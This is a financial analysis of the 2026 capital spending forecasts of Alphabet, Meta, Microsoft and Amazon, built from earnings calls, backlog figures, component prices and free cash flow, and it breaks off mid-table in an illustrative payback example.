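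These sales make the growth of the backlog harder to interpret. Google Cloud's backlog rose to $462 billion from about $240 billion a quarter earlier, the figure TMGM gives. The new total includes the TPU sales and also contracts with an original term of a year or less, which Alphabet had not counted before. The short contracts added only about $7.3 billion, but the TPU sales could have added much more.

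Justin Post of Bank of America asked Ashkenazi to split the growth between TPUs and cloud services. Ashkenazi would say only that most of the backlog was still ordinary cloud contracts. "Most" could mean as little as just over $231 billion, which would mean ordinary contracts had not grown since December. The true figure is probably much higher, but Alphabet has not disclosed enough to show how much of the doubling was new demand for its data centers. Pichai also declined to discuss the margins on individual AI contracts after Post mentioned deals of $100 billion. Deals of that size suggest the backlog relies heavily on a few AI developers.

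In connection with some TPU sales, Alphabet agreed to guarantee payments for other companies' data centers and power supplies. At the end of March, it could have owed up to $28.4 billion under its data center guarantees, including any unrelated to TPUs. If a company defaults on its lease, Alphabet may have to pay, but it can also take over the building or sublet it. These guarantees help customers find space for the chips, but Alphabet's capex does not include the potential liability.

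Just over half of the backlog is due to become revenue within 24 months. That averages about $29 billion a quarter before any new contracts, nearly 50% more than Google Cloud's total revenue in the first quarter. A small share of the TPU part will become revenue late in 2026, and most of it will in 2027.

Doug Anmuth of JP Morgan asked whether the current path of capex would be enough to serve such a large backlog, which had built up in a single quarter and would probably keep growing. Ashkenazi answered that Alphabet had increased capex in each of the past several years to meet demand from customers and its own businesses, and would do so again. She cited the growth of Search and Google Cloud as evidence of the return on that investment.

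This explains why Alphabet wanted to spend more, but Ashkenazi did not say whether the spending would be enough. The chips that Alphabet sells outright will need little space in its own data centers, but most of the backlog is for services that Google has to run itself. Just over half of the backlog is due by March 2028. Data centers often take years to build, so Google will have to deliver much of what is due by then from sites already under construction in April 2026.

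## Meta: $125–145 billion

On April 29, Meta raised its forecast for 2026 capex from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. In its release, Meta attributed the increase to higher component pricing and, "to a lesser extent", to extra data center costs for capacity in future years. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said on Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that most of the increase was due to component costs, "particularly memory pricing".

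"Most" implies that more than $5 billion of the increase was for higher prices, but neither Zuckerberg nor Li gave an exact split. That money would add no capacity, because Meta was paying more for hardware it already planned to buy. The rest would pay for additional building work, mostly for capacity that would open after 2026. The middle of the range therefore rose by 8%, but the compute Meta would have running by December changed little.

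The middle of the new range is 87% above the $72.2 billion Meta spent in 2025. Before the announcement, analysts had expected Meta to spend about $125 billion, the bottom of the range.

### Why the expense forecast stayed the same

Meta left its January forecast for total 2026 expenses unchanged at $162–169 billion. These expenses include pay, cloud rentals and depreciation but not capital spending itself, so most of the extra $10 billion will reduce profit after 2026.

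Suppose Meta spent the full $10 billion on servers with a six-year useful life and installed them at an even pace from May to December. The average server would be in use for four months of 2026. In billions of dollars, the extra depreciation for the year would be:

10 ÷ 6 × 4 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.56

This is small compared with the $7 billion width of Meta's expense range. The real effect was probably even smaller, because some of the money was for data centers that Meta would not start depreciating until later. Past purchases had already raised first-quarter depreciation 54% from a year earlier, to $6.0 billion, but Meta had allowed for higher depreciation in its January forecast.

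Meta was also planning to lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Meta wants to spend more even after it lost $80 billion* (2026). On Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026) that evening, Michael Nathanson of MoffettNathanson said he was surprised that the savings had not changed the expense forecast. Li replied that Meta now expected to spend less on pay, but that the cost of the layoffs would offset the savings in 2026. Severance came to $1.2 billion in the second quarter, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). The job cuts therefore did little to pay for extra depreciation in 2026, but they should help more in 2027, when Meta will have the savings without the severance.

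Li said the start dates of Meta's cloud contracts were another big uncertainty. Chad Heaton, a vice president of finance, said the rented capacity would arrive gradually during 2026 and 2027. Any delay would lower expenses in 2026.

Meta's expenses were $33.4 billion in the first quarter. They would have to average $43–45 billion a quarter for the rest of the year to reach the full-year expense forecast, so the forecast already included a steep increase.

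### The two figures for first-quarter capex

Meta's first-quarter capex is reported as both $19.84 billion and $18.99 billion. The lower figure covers only cash purchases, which were $18.997 billion before the last digit was cut off. The higher figure also includes principal payments on leases. Meta's forecast includes these payments too, so the higher figure is the right one to compare with it. The four companies' combined total of $130.65 billion also uses the higher figure.

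| Billions of dollars | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 24.0 | 32.2 | +34% |
| Purchases of property and equipment | 12.9 | 19.0 | +47% |
| Principal repaid on finance leases | 0.8 | 0.8 | +12% |
| Capex (the two items above) | 13.7 | 19.8 | +45% |
| Free cash flow | 10.3 | 12.4 | +20% |

Meta's first-quarter capex was lower than the previous quarter's $22.1 billion. To reach its forecast, Meta would have to spend an average of $35–42 billion in each remaining quarter, 77–110% more than in the first. Alphabet would need an increase of 35–44% to reach its own forecast.

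Some of Meta's upcoming spending was to pay for assets it already had. The value of its property and equipment rose by $18.4 billion in the quarter, after roughly $6 billion of depreciation, so the company must have added about $24 billion of assets, about $5 billion more than it paid in cash. Most of the difference was probably equipment and construction work that Meta had received but not yet paid for, since its accounts payable grew by $4.4 billion.

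Meta's operations generated $124.0 billion of cash in the twelve months to March, slightly less than the bottom of the new capex range. Barton Crockett, an analyst at Rosenblatt, asked Li how far Meta would push capex before its free cash flow and debt became a concern. Li set no limit, saying Meta was not "optimizing for a specific cash flow level this year" because the investment opportunities were too important to pass up.

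### Li's remark about underestimating compute

Li also told analysts that Meta had "continued to underestimate our compute needs" even while adding capacity quickly. Quiroz-Gutierrez presented this as the reason for the higher 2026 forecast, but Li was answering a question about 2027. Mark Shmulik of Bernstein had noted that other companies expected a large increase in capex that year, and asked how Meta's 2026 results might affect its own plans.

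Li declined to give a figure for 2027 because Meta was still working out how much capacity it would need. She said its past estimates had been too low because AI kept advancing and Meta's teams kept finding new projects. Employees had also begun to use AI agents in their work.

The remark is relevant to the smaller cause of the April increase, which was early work on data centers. If Meta keeps underestimating its needs, it has good reason to start more of them early. The larger cause was higher component prices, and memory would have become more expensive even if Meta had predicted its needs perfectly.

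On the second call, Nathanson asked whether the underestimates had reduced Meta's revenue growth. Li said the budget process made sure that the projects most important to engagement and revenue got enough compute, though probably every team would have liked "a little more compute right now".

### Custom chips and AMD chips

Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was trying to get more for its money by using a wider range of chips. Alongside new Nvidia systems, it was installing more than 1 gigawatt of custom chips that it was developing with the chip designer Broadcom, and "significant amounts" of chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors. The gigawatt figure refers to the electrical power needed to run the chips, and 1 gigawatt is as much as the whole data center that Meta later announced for El Paso, Texas, would use.

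Zuckerberg did not say how much this would save or how quickly Meta would install the chips. Custom chips can be cheaper because Meta doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them and can design them for its own work, such as ranking posts and ads. Buying from AMD also gives Meta an alternative when it negotiates with Nvidia. But servers need memory whoever makes their processors, so the plan does little to reduce memory costs, the main reason for the higher forecast.

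### The dispute over returns

Unlike Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, Meta cannot point to cloud revenue and signed contracts when investors ask what its data centers earn. In a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), Dave Lee argued that investors were right to question the return on Meta's AI spending when "its only client is itself". Kwok (2026) wrote in Reuters Breakingviews that Meta has no cloud business to cushion its infrastructure spending, and called the payoff unclear and slow.

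Meta's returns are harder to measure because it has no cloud business. Outsiders could see income from rented servers, but they can't see how much Meta's servers contribute to advertising. The returns aren't necessarily lower, since a server that improves ads could earn more than one that Meta rents out. Melissa Otto, head of Visible Alpha research at S&P Global, said the higher forecast raised the question of "the real ROI", or return on investment. She told Gerut (2026), in *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast*, that investors were getting a little frustrated with how much cash Meta was using.

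Lee also doubted that Meta needed to build so much. Apple, whose capex was about a tenth of Meta's, was improving its Siri assistant with Google's help, and Meta could have made a similar deal with an AI developer. Zuckerberg thinks AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, work better when one company optimizes everything from the data center to the product. Lee accepted that owning the model could save money for a company with billions of users.

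#### Advertising revenue

Meta's best evidence that AI pays is its advertising business. Ad revenue rose 33% to $55.0 billion in the first quarter, or 29% excluding the effect of exchange rates. Meta showed 19% more ads than a year earlier and charged 12% more per ad. Li said AI had contributed by ranking posts better, which increased the time people spent watching Instagram's short videos by 10%. Li also said improvements to two of Meta's ad models had raised the conversion rate (the share of viewers who do what the advertiser wants) by more than 6% for one type of ad.

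Matt Britzman, an analyst at Hargreaves Lansdown, called Meta "one of the clearest examples" of heavy investment producing returns in a core business, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Meta's accounts are consistent with this. Operating income was $5.3 billion higher than in the same quarter of 2025, or about $21 billion at an annual rate. If AI had caused the whole increase, that would be a good return on the $72.2 billion of capex in 2025. But some of the increase would have happened anyway, and Li attributed part of the rise in ad prices to a stronger economy and exchange rates.

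The ad growth is also of little use in judging Meta Superintelligence Labs, which needs much of the new compute. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, had only recently begun to run Meta AI, the company's assistant. Li told Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan that Meta was still improving its ad systems in other ways before making more use of large language models to rank ads. Meta does not publish how much capex goes to advertising and how much to the lab, so investors can't tell how much of the $125–145 billion the ad results justify.

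#### Zuckerberg's answer

Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked Zuckerberg what he would watch over the next one to two years to make sure the spending earned a healthy return. Zuckerberg called this "a very technical question". He said he would look first at whether the models were good enough to support a great product, then at how quickly people adopted it, and then at how much money it made. He said he did not think Meta had "a very precise plan" for how each product would grow.

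This is how Meta has usually worked, but it gives investors no figure or date for judging the AI spending. Early signs showed people using Meta AI more often and businesses' AI agents handling more than 10 million customer conversations a week, up from 1 million at the start of the year. Most businesses did not yet pay for the agents. Li suggested that Meta could eventually earn commissions from its personal agents or charge for a premium version.

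Meta's newer services show how long it can take to make money this way. Threads, its text-based social network, had more than 150 million daily users, but Li did not expect it to contribute much to revenue growth in 2026. She also did not expect ads in WhatsApp's Status feature to contribute much for several years, though hundreds of millions of people saw them every day. AI servers lose value much faster than a social network does, so a similar delay would be more expensive. Investors had also seen Reality Labs, Meta's virtual reality and smart glasses division, lose about $80 billion since late 2020.

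#### Whether Meta can slow down

Li told Shmulik that if Meta needed less compute than expected, it could bring capacity online more slowly or spend less in later years. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its quarterly accounts, partly supports this. At the end of March, Meta had $237.7 billion of contracts it could not cancel, but only $42.3 billion was due in the rest of 2026. Even if all $42.3 billion were capex, it would be at most 40% of what Meta still had to spend to reach its forecast. Judging by these contracts alone, Meta could therefore have cut its 2026 capex considerably.

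Rent would be much harder to cut. Many of the $237.7 billion of contracts were for cloud capacity. Meta had also signed $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet begun, including some on data centers and some that would run for 30 years. The contracts and leases together were about twice Meta's 2025 revenue, and it signed about $24 billion of further contracts in April. Some of its cloud deals were more flexible. Meta had agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of capacity over five years, but its obligation would shrink if the provider found other customers.

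A company with a cloud business can also rent out capacity it doesn't need. Meta soon began considering this too, as Zuckerberg confirmed in July (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Hoffman (*Meta money grab is a plea to investors*, 2026) thought the plan could look bad because technology companies had said for years that they were short of compute. At worst, it might mean that Meta had no better use for its chips.

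On the July earnings call, Zuckerberg said Meta was receiving many offers for its compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". That would make spare capacity easy to sell while the shortage lasted. But if Meta ended up with too much capacity because demand for AI was weaker than expected, other companies would probably have too much as well, and prices would fall.

In October, Zuckerberg said "Our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026). Ad revenue was still growing by 26% (EconoTimes, *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains*, 2026), but total costs had risen by 68% and the operating margin had halved to 20%. AI was only part of the reason, because the costs also included billions of dollars in legal settlements (Gerut, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, 2026).

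## Microsoft: about $190 billion

On April 29, Microsoft forecast capital spending of roughly $190 billion for calendar 2026, including about $25 billion from higher component prices. This was Microsoft's first forecast for the year, while Alphabet and Meta raised existing forecasts that day. Microsoft's figure was about $35 billion, or 23%, above the average analyst estimate of $154.6 billion.

Hood referred to "these additional investments" on the call, which suggests that Microsoft's own plan had also grown. She didn't say what it had been before.

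Without the $25 billion from higher prices, the forecast would be about $165 billion, only about $10 billion more than analysts expected. Higher prices could explain up to 70% of the surprise. The true share was probably lower, because some analysts must have allowed for Hood's January warning about memory prices.

The $165 billion is 40% above Microsoft's 2025 spending of about $118 billion. If Hood's $25 billion covered all price increases since 2025, Microsoft planned to buy about 40% more equipment and buildings. If it covered only increases beyond a budget that already assumed somewhat higher prices, the real growth was smaller.

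Hood said she had given the $25 billion price effect to help analysts estimate volumes, and that it was that large because spending leaned toward short-lived assets. If these assets make up two thirds of the year's capex, Microsoft would spend about $127 billion on them. The same equipment would cost about $102 billion without the price increases, so higher prices would add about a quarter to the cost.

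### Spending in the first half of the year

Microsoft's capital spending was $31.9 billion from January to March, 49% more than a year earlier. That was 15% less than the previous quarter's $37.5 billion and below the $34.9 billion that analysts expected, according to RTÉ's *Microsoft expects strong cloud business growth, plans record capital spending*.

Hood had predicted the decline in January, and it is a poor indicator of demand. Finance leases fell from $6.7 billion to $4.7 billion, accounting for $2.0 billion of the $5.6 billion drop. Jonathan Neilson, Microsoft's head of investor relations, attributed this to when particular leases began, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Expects Cloud Business to Beat Wall Street Forecasts* (2026). Cash payments for property and equipment rose by $1.0 billion, and Microsoft added about a gigawatt of data center capacity, as it had in the previous quarter.

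About $21 billion of the quarter's capex went to short-lived assets, mainly AI processors (GPUs) and general-purpose processors (CPUs). The other $11 billion or so, including the finance leases, went to long-lived assets.

Hood forecast capex of over $40 billion for April to June, while analysts had expected $37.5 billion. Higher component prices would account for about $5 billion of the increase from the first quarter, and finance leases would also add to it. Without the higher prices, capex would rise by about 10%, to just over $35 billion.

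| Microsoft's capex in 2026, in billions of dollars | Total | Part due to higher component pricing |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 31.9 | not disclosed |
| April–June (forecast) | over 40 | about 5 |
| July–December (remainder) | about 118 | up to 20 |
| Full year (forecast) | about 190 | about 25 |

Subtracting $31.9 billion and $40 billion from $190 billion leaves about $118 billion for July to December, so Microsoft would have to spend about as much in those six months as it did in all of 2025. The average of $59 billion a quarter is more than the $46.7 billion of cash its operations generated in the first quarter, although the finance leases in the total would require little cash at the start.

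### Whether Microsoft could spend that much

Karl Keirstead, an analyst at UBS, put the second-half figure at about $120 billion. He asked Hood how confident she was of reaching it while components were scarce, and whether Microsoft would have to rely more on partners.

Hood said she felt "quite good about our ability to work through the physical limitations". Much of the money was for GPUs, CPUs and storage, which Microsoft can install faster than it can build a data center. She also expected to speed up deliveries and get new equipment earning revenue sooner. Chief executive Satya Nadella had said earlier in the call that since January, Microsoft had cut the time from a GPU's delivery to its first use by nearly 20% in its biggest regions, and that its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin had opened six weeks early.

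Hood's answer is reasonable for the equipment, but servers also need a finished building with power. Partners supply some of that space, and Hood did not answer the question about them.

Microsoft spent $41 billion in April to June, as forecast, but only $45.2 billion in July to September, when it had expected more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Hood attributed the shortfall partly to third parties delivering capacity late (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). By then Microsoft had lowered its 2026 forecast to about $170 billion, but $15 billion of the reduction came from the July change in how it classified leases. The remaining $5 billion is less than 3% of the April forecast, so Hood's confidence was mostly justified.

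### Hood's reasons for confidence

Hood told investors that Microsoft remained confident in the return on its spending because of stronger demand, growing use of its products and gains in efficiency. She expected demand to exceed supply at least through 2026, even with the extra investment.

Azure's results support the claim about demand. Its revenue grew 40% in the first quarter, or 39% excluding exchange rates, compared with Microsoft's January forecast of 37–38%. Hood said Azure beat the forecast because Microsoft had delivered capacity earlier in the quarter and customers had used it, which is consistent with a lack of machines holding back sales. She forecast growth of 39–40% for April to June, above the 36.7% that analysts expected. She also forecast a modest acceleration in the second half of the year.

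Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley asked where customers would find the money. Technology chiefs surveyed by his firm were enthusiastic about Microsoft but did not expect their overall technology budgets to grow any faster. Nadella answered that AI agents would pay for themselves by cutting costs or raising revenue, and that companies would move money into technology from other parts of their budgets. Some customers may well do this, but Nadella gave no figures for how much had moved so far.

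#### The AI business

Microsoft's AI business had reached a revenue rate of $37 billion a year, up 123%, or about $20 billion, from a year earlier. This includes sales of computing capacity to AI developers such as OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own AI products.

That is fast growth for a business that already brings in about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. The business's revenue is still small next to the $118 billion of capex in 2025, although some of that capex was for other services and some had yet to produce any revenue. Microsoft did not publish the AI business's profit. Hood said only that its margins were better than those of the cloud business at the same stage.

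Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant for Word, Excel and other office software, had also risen since January, from 15 million to 20 million. Nadella said weekly engagement with Copilot now matched that of the email program Outlook. But Microsoft had over 450 million paid business seats for its office software, so fewer than 5% of them had Copilot.

Many customers were also paying 20–40% less than the list price of $30 a month, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm. At the list price, 20 million seats would bring in $7.2 billion a year. If every customer had such a discount, those seats would bring in $4.3–5.8 billion.

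When a customer pays a fixed monthly price per user, heavier use of Copilot raises Microsoft's costs but not its revenue. Hood listed growing use of GitHub Copilot, the assistant for programmers, among the reasons for lower cloud margins. Microsoft was about to start charging for that product by usage, and Nadella expected all of the company's per-user businesses to combine per-user fees with usage charges. At least until the pricing changes, the "increasing product usage" that Hood cited is better evidence that Microsoft needs compute than that it earns a return on it.

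#### The backlog

The $627 billion backlog had grown by only $2 billion since December. Most of the past year's growth came in the last quarter of 2025, when OpenAI and its rival Anthropic made large commitments to Azure. Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* shows a rise from $392 billion to $625 billion in that quarter.

These AI developers matter much more to Microsoft's future revenue than to its current revenue. Microsoft reported in July that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the fiscal year to June 2026 came from customers other than the developers of the most advanced models. But OpenAI alone made up nearly half of the backlog, so much of the contracted growth depended on whether a few AI companies could pay.

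Two days before the April call, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their partnership. Microsoft kept its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030 but lost the exclusive right to resell OpenAI's products through the cloud. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at Valoir, pointed out in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft beats expectations but its guidance comes up light, disappointing investors* (2026) that OpenAI would have more freedom to shop around for infrastructure. This threatened future contracts more than those already in the backlog, which rose to $678 billion by the end of June. All of that increase came from customers other than the leading AI developers.

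### Capex and revenue growth

Before the results, investors had worried that capex would grow faster than revenue (Otto, 2026). Mark Moerdler of Bernstein told Hood on the call that there was "a bit of a disconnect" between the two growth rates. In the first quarter, capex had grown by 49% and revenue by 18%. Moerdler asked how long the spending would take to produce revenue, and how much of it was for replacing old equipment or for Microsoft's own products.

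Hood said Azure was already large and that she expected it to grow faster in the second half of the year. She said spending on short-lived assets tracked revenue, unlike spending on long-lived ones, and that the timing of leases could distort total capex. She added that revenue from office software for businesses was also accelerating, that Microsoft had over $600 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver, and that new equipment takes time to generate revenue.

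Hood was right that a gap between the growth rates is not alarming in itself. Suppose a company has 100 servers and buys 20 more in one year and 30 in the next. Its purchases rise by 50% in the second year, but its total number of servers rises by only 25%, from 120 to 150. If revenue depends on the number of servers, it will also grow by about 25%, even if every new server is as profitable as the old ones.

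Comparing Microsoft's capex with its total revenue makes the return on data centers look worse than it is, because the total also includes businesses that need few new data centers, such as Windows and Xbox. In October the company published Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time. Azure brought in $33.2 billion of the $92.3 billion total for July to September. Its revenue had grown by 48%, while revenue from everything else had grown by about 7%.

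Her distinction between short-lived and long-lived assets is less convincing. Based on the rounded shares that Microsoft gave, spending on short-lived assets rose by more than 50%, from roughly $17 billion in the July–September 2025 quarter to $27 billion in the April–June 2026 quarter, while total capex rose by only 17%. Spending on buildings cannot explain the disconnect if spending on the equipment inside them was growing faster.

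Profit is a better test than either growth rate. Microsoft's operating income in the first quarter rose about $6 billion from a year earlier, or about $25 billion at an annual rate. That is about a fifth of its 2025 capex, which would be a good return if the spending had caused the whole increase. But some of the increase came from exchange rates and businesses that would have grown anyway, and Microsoft had not yet charged most of the cost of its new equipment against profit.

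Some of that cost has reduced the gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business, which fell by about one percentage point a quarter, from 68% in July to September 2025 to 65% in April to June 2026. Hood had forecast 64% for that last quarter. Cloud revenue grew enough that the business's gross profit still rose, from about $33 billion to $39 billion a quarter.

Microsoft's shares fell by more than 2% after the April results but, after the company gave its forecasts, recovered to their closing price. Google Cloud had just reported much faster growth than Azure, from a smaller base, and Wettemann said the market had "wanted to be wowed". Holger Mueller of Constellation Research gave Microsoft credit for keeping its free cash flow positive despite the spending.

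Azure grew faster than Hood had predicted. Its growth rose to 43% in April to June and 48% in July to September. Capex in July to September was 30% higher than a year earlier, a slowdown that came partly from the change in lease classification. Microsoft's overall revenue grew by 19% that quarter, still more slowly than capex.

Hood did not tell Moerdler how much of the spending was for replacement. Investors need that figure to judge how much growth to expect from the $190 billion, because replacing an old server adds less revenue than installing an extra one. The figure will also become more important over time. If servers last about six years, as Microsoft assumes, the company will have to replace most of those it bought in 2026 by around 2032 to keep the same number running.

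## Amazon: about $200 billion, unchanged

Amazon was the only one of the four companies to leave an existing forecast unchanged on April 29. Its release gave no capex figure for the year. On the call that evening, Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked Jassy how much Amazon would need to invest over the next couple of years to serve its backlog. According to AllMind's *AMZN Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Jassy replied, "I do not have a new update on capital", and added that the plan was "largely the same". The plan dated from February, and Jassy had repeated the figure of approximately $200 billion in an April letter to shareholders. Amazon later raised the forecast to $220 billion.

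### Memory prices

Shweta Khajuria of Wolfe Research asked Jassy how rising memory and storage prices might affect capex in 2026 and 2027. He said the cost of components, particularly memory, had "skyrocketed". Amazon had noticed the trend in the second half of 2025 and arranged a large amount of supply early. Jassy thought the company had done a good job of avoiding a shortage, but he did not estimate the effect on capex in either year.

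This doesn't explain how Amazon's budget stayed the same while Microsoft was allowing $25 billion for higher component prices. Those prices added about 15% to the rest of Microsoft's forecast. About three quarters of Amazon's budget goes to AWS, and a 15% increase on that share would be more than $20 billion, which is a lot to attribute to rounding in a forecast of "about $200 billion".

Amazon may have bought some of its memory before prices rose, though Jassy mentioned securing supply but not fixing the price. It may also have budgeted for expensive memory from the start. Amazon's forecast came three days after TrendForce sharply raised its prediction for first-quarter DRAM prices, whereas Meta's came five days before. Alphabet, which also gave its forecast after TrendForce's revision, did not blame component prices in April either. Amazon may also have been getting less equipment for the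 same $200 billion.

Jassy also saw an advantage in the shortage. Memory makers were serving their largest customers first, so businesses that ran their own servers were struggling to get parts. Some of these businesses had talked for months about moving to the cloud and were now moving faster.

### What the spending is for

Amazon does not break down the $200 billion by business. Its finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, said only that first-quarter capex was primarily for AWS and generative AI. The closest breakdown is in the company's accounts, which list additions to property and equipment by segment. The 2024 and 2025 figures below come from Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, and the quarterly figures come from its 10-Q. These additions are a broader measure than Amazon's cash capex.

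| Additions to property and equipment, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 53.3 | 96.5 | 20.5 | 41.5 |
| North America | 24.3 | 35.9 | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| International | 6.6 | 7.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Corporate | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 85.8 | 142.4 | 27.4 | 54.8 |
| AWS share | 62% | 68% | 75% | 76% |

The first-quarter share may overstate AWS's share for the whole year, as it did in 2025. If AWS's full-year share is 68–76%, it would receive $136–152 billion of the $200 billion, leaving $48–64 billion for everything else.

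#### Chips and power

Amazon does not publish how much it spends on chips. It received more than 2.1 million AI chips over twelve months, and more than half were Trainium chips, which Amazon designs itself. It also planned to install more than a million Nvidia GPUs, starting in 2026.

Jassy expects Trainium to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars of capex a year "at scale". He says Trainium2 offers about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, so the same work would cost about 23% less. If Amazon's own costs fell by that much, it would have to spend about $67 billion a year on Trainium, instead of $87 billion on GPUs, to save $20 billion. That $67 billion is close to half of AWS's likely capex for 2026, so the full saving is probably some way off. Amazon could save more per chip, though, because it avoids Nvidia's profit margin, as Meta does with its custom chips.

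AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, and Jassy expects its total capacity to double by the end of 2027. OpenAI has agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and Anthropic will get up to 5 gigawatts. Together, these two customers could need nearly twice the capacity AWS added in 2025. Amazon gives no dollar figure for power.

#### Warehouses and satellites

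The North America and International segments include Amazon's stores, warehouses and delivery network. Their additions also include a share of the company's servers and networking equipment, which Amazon allocates according to use. The $11.1 billion for North America is therefore not all for warehouses, and some of its increase may be for AI.

Amazon has committed more than $4 billion to expanding its delivery network in rural areas. Even if Amazon spent all of that in 2026, it would be less than a tenth of the roughly $50 billion or more available outside AWS. Olsavsky said every large US warehouse that Amazon opened in 2026 would have its latest robots, but did not give their cost.

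Satellites contribute less to capex than their prominence in Amazon's announcements suggests, because Amazon was still recording most of the cost of building and launching satellites for Leo, its planned internet service, as an expense. Olsavsky expected to start treating some of these costs as assets in the fourth quarter, after the service opened to customers, which could raise capex even if satellite spending stayed the same. Amazon's agreement to buy the satellite company Globalstar, worth about $10.9 billion including debt, falls outside capex, like Alphabet's purchase of Intersect.

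### Capex in the first quarter

Amazon's first-quarter capex is reported as either $43.2 billion or $44.2 billion. The lower figure subtracts the $969 million that Amazon received from asset sales and incentives. It is the one comparable with the $128.3 billion for 2025, and the four companies' combined $130.65 billion also uses it.

Amazon's first-quarter capex was 78% higher than a year earlier. To reach $200 billion, Amazon would have to spend an average of about $52 billion a quarter for the rest of the year, 21% more than in the first quarter. Alphabet and Meta would need much larger increases to reach their forecasts.

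### AWS growth and customer commitments

Jassy's case for the spending starts with AWS, whose revenue rose 28% to $37.6 billion in the first quarter, its fastest growth in 15 quarters. Growth was 17% a year earlier, and the last time AWS grew at 28%, it was about half the size. Jassy wrote in the shareholder letter that AWS could be growing faster with more capacity, because it was selling new capacity as soon as it was installed and still could not serve all its customers. Two large customers had asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity on Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Amazon refused because other customers needed it too.

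Amazon attributes its rise in capex primarily to AI, but AI directly accounted for less than half of AWS's revenue growth over the previous year. AWS's AI revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $15 billion, about a tenth of the AWS total. Total AWS revenue, measured the same way, was $33 billion higher than a year before, and some of the AI revenue may already have existed then.

Jassy argues that AI also increases demand for ordinary cloud services. AI agents use databases and other software, and much of the work of refining a model runs on general-purpose processors. Olsavsky said that customers who spent more on AI also spent more on AWS's other services. This is plausible, but Amazon has not published figures showing how much of the growth in ordinary services depends on AI.

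Jassy's other main argument in the letter was that Amazon already had customer commitments for "a substantial portion" of AWS's 2026 capex, much of which would bring in revenue only in 2027 and 2028. On the call, he said revenue commitments for Trainium alone exceeded $225 billion.

Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked how much of the backlog came from customers other than the big AI labs. Jassy said the $364 billion backlog had "reasonable breadth" and did not come from just one or two customers. That figure excluded a new Anthropic deal worth more than $100 billion.

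According to the accounts, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion commitment to AWS in the first quarter. If most of that $138 billion is still to be delivered, OpenAI makes up more than a third of the backlog. Adding the new Anthropic deal would bring the two companies' combined share to about half.

Amazon is also helping to finance both customers. It invested $15 billion in OpenAI in the first quarter and agreed to invest another $35 billion, subject to conditions. After the quarter ended, it invested $5 billion in Anthropic and agreed to make up to $20 billion more available as it delivers computing capacity. If Amazon pays out the full $75 billion, its investments will equal nearly a third of what the two companies have promised to spend. The contracts are still commitments, but they are weaker evidence of demand than contracts with customers Amazon doesn't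 finance.

### The fall in free cash flow

Investors objected mainly that capex was using up nearly all the cash Amazon generated. Free cash flow for the twelve months to March fell by 95% from a year earlier, to $1.2 billion, because capex grew by $59.3 billion while operating cash flow grew by $34.6 billion.

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations ($ billion) | Capex ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
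|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 113.9 | 88.0 | 25.9 |
| June 2025 | 121.1 | 103.0 | 18.2 |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |

Amazon highlights the twelve-month figure because its cash flow varies with the seasons. In the first quarter, free cash flow was minus $17.2 billion, compared with minus $7.2 billion a year earlier. If annual operating cash flow stayed at $148.5 billion, capex of $200 billion would exceed it by about $51 billion, a far bigger gap than the same calculation gives for Alphabet.

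Free cash flow also leaves out the $15 billion that Amazon invested in OpenAI. Amazon raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt during the quarter, which increased its total from $65.6 billion to $119.1 billion. The borrowing more than covered the quarter's shortfall, and Amazon ended March with $143.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, $20 billion more than in December.

When Amazon announced the $200 billion plan in February, its shares fell 11% in after-hours trading, according to Fortune (2026). In April they fell nearly 2% and then rose about 3%. The summary in MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) still listed heavy capital spending and pressure on cash flow as a negative.

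### Jassy's account of how the spending pays back

Jassy accepts that free cash flow will suffer for a while, because AWS pays for land, power, buildings and equipment 6 to 24 months before it can start billing customers. The buildings last more than 30 years, and the chips, servers and networking gear last five to six. When capex is growing much faster than revenue, AWS is paying for more capacity than it has put to use. Jassy says cumulative free cash flow from an investment becomes "quite attractive" a couple of years after the assets enter service.

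Suppose, for example, that a company invests $10 billion in the first year, $15 billion in the second and $22.5 billion in each year after that. Each investment earns 40% of its cost per year, after running costs, for five years, starting the year after it is made.

| Year | New investment ($ billion) | Cash from earlier investments ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
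| 2 | 15 | 4 | −11 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 10 | −12.5 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 19 | −3.5 |
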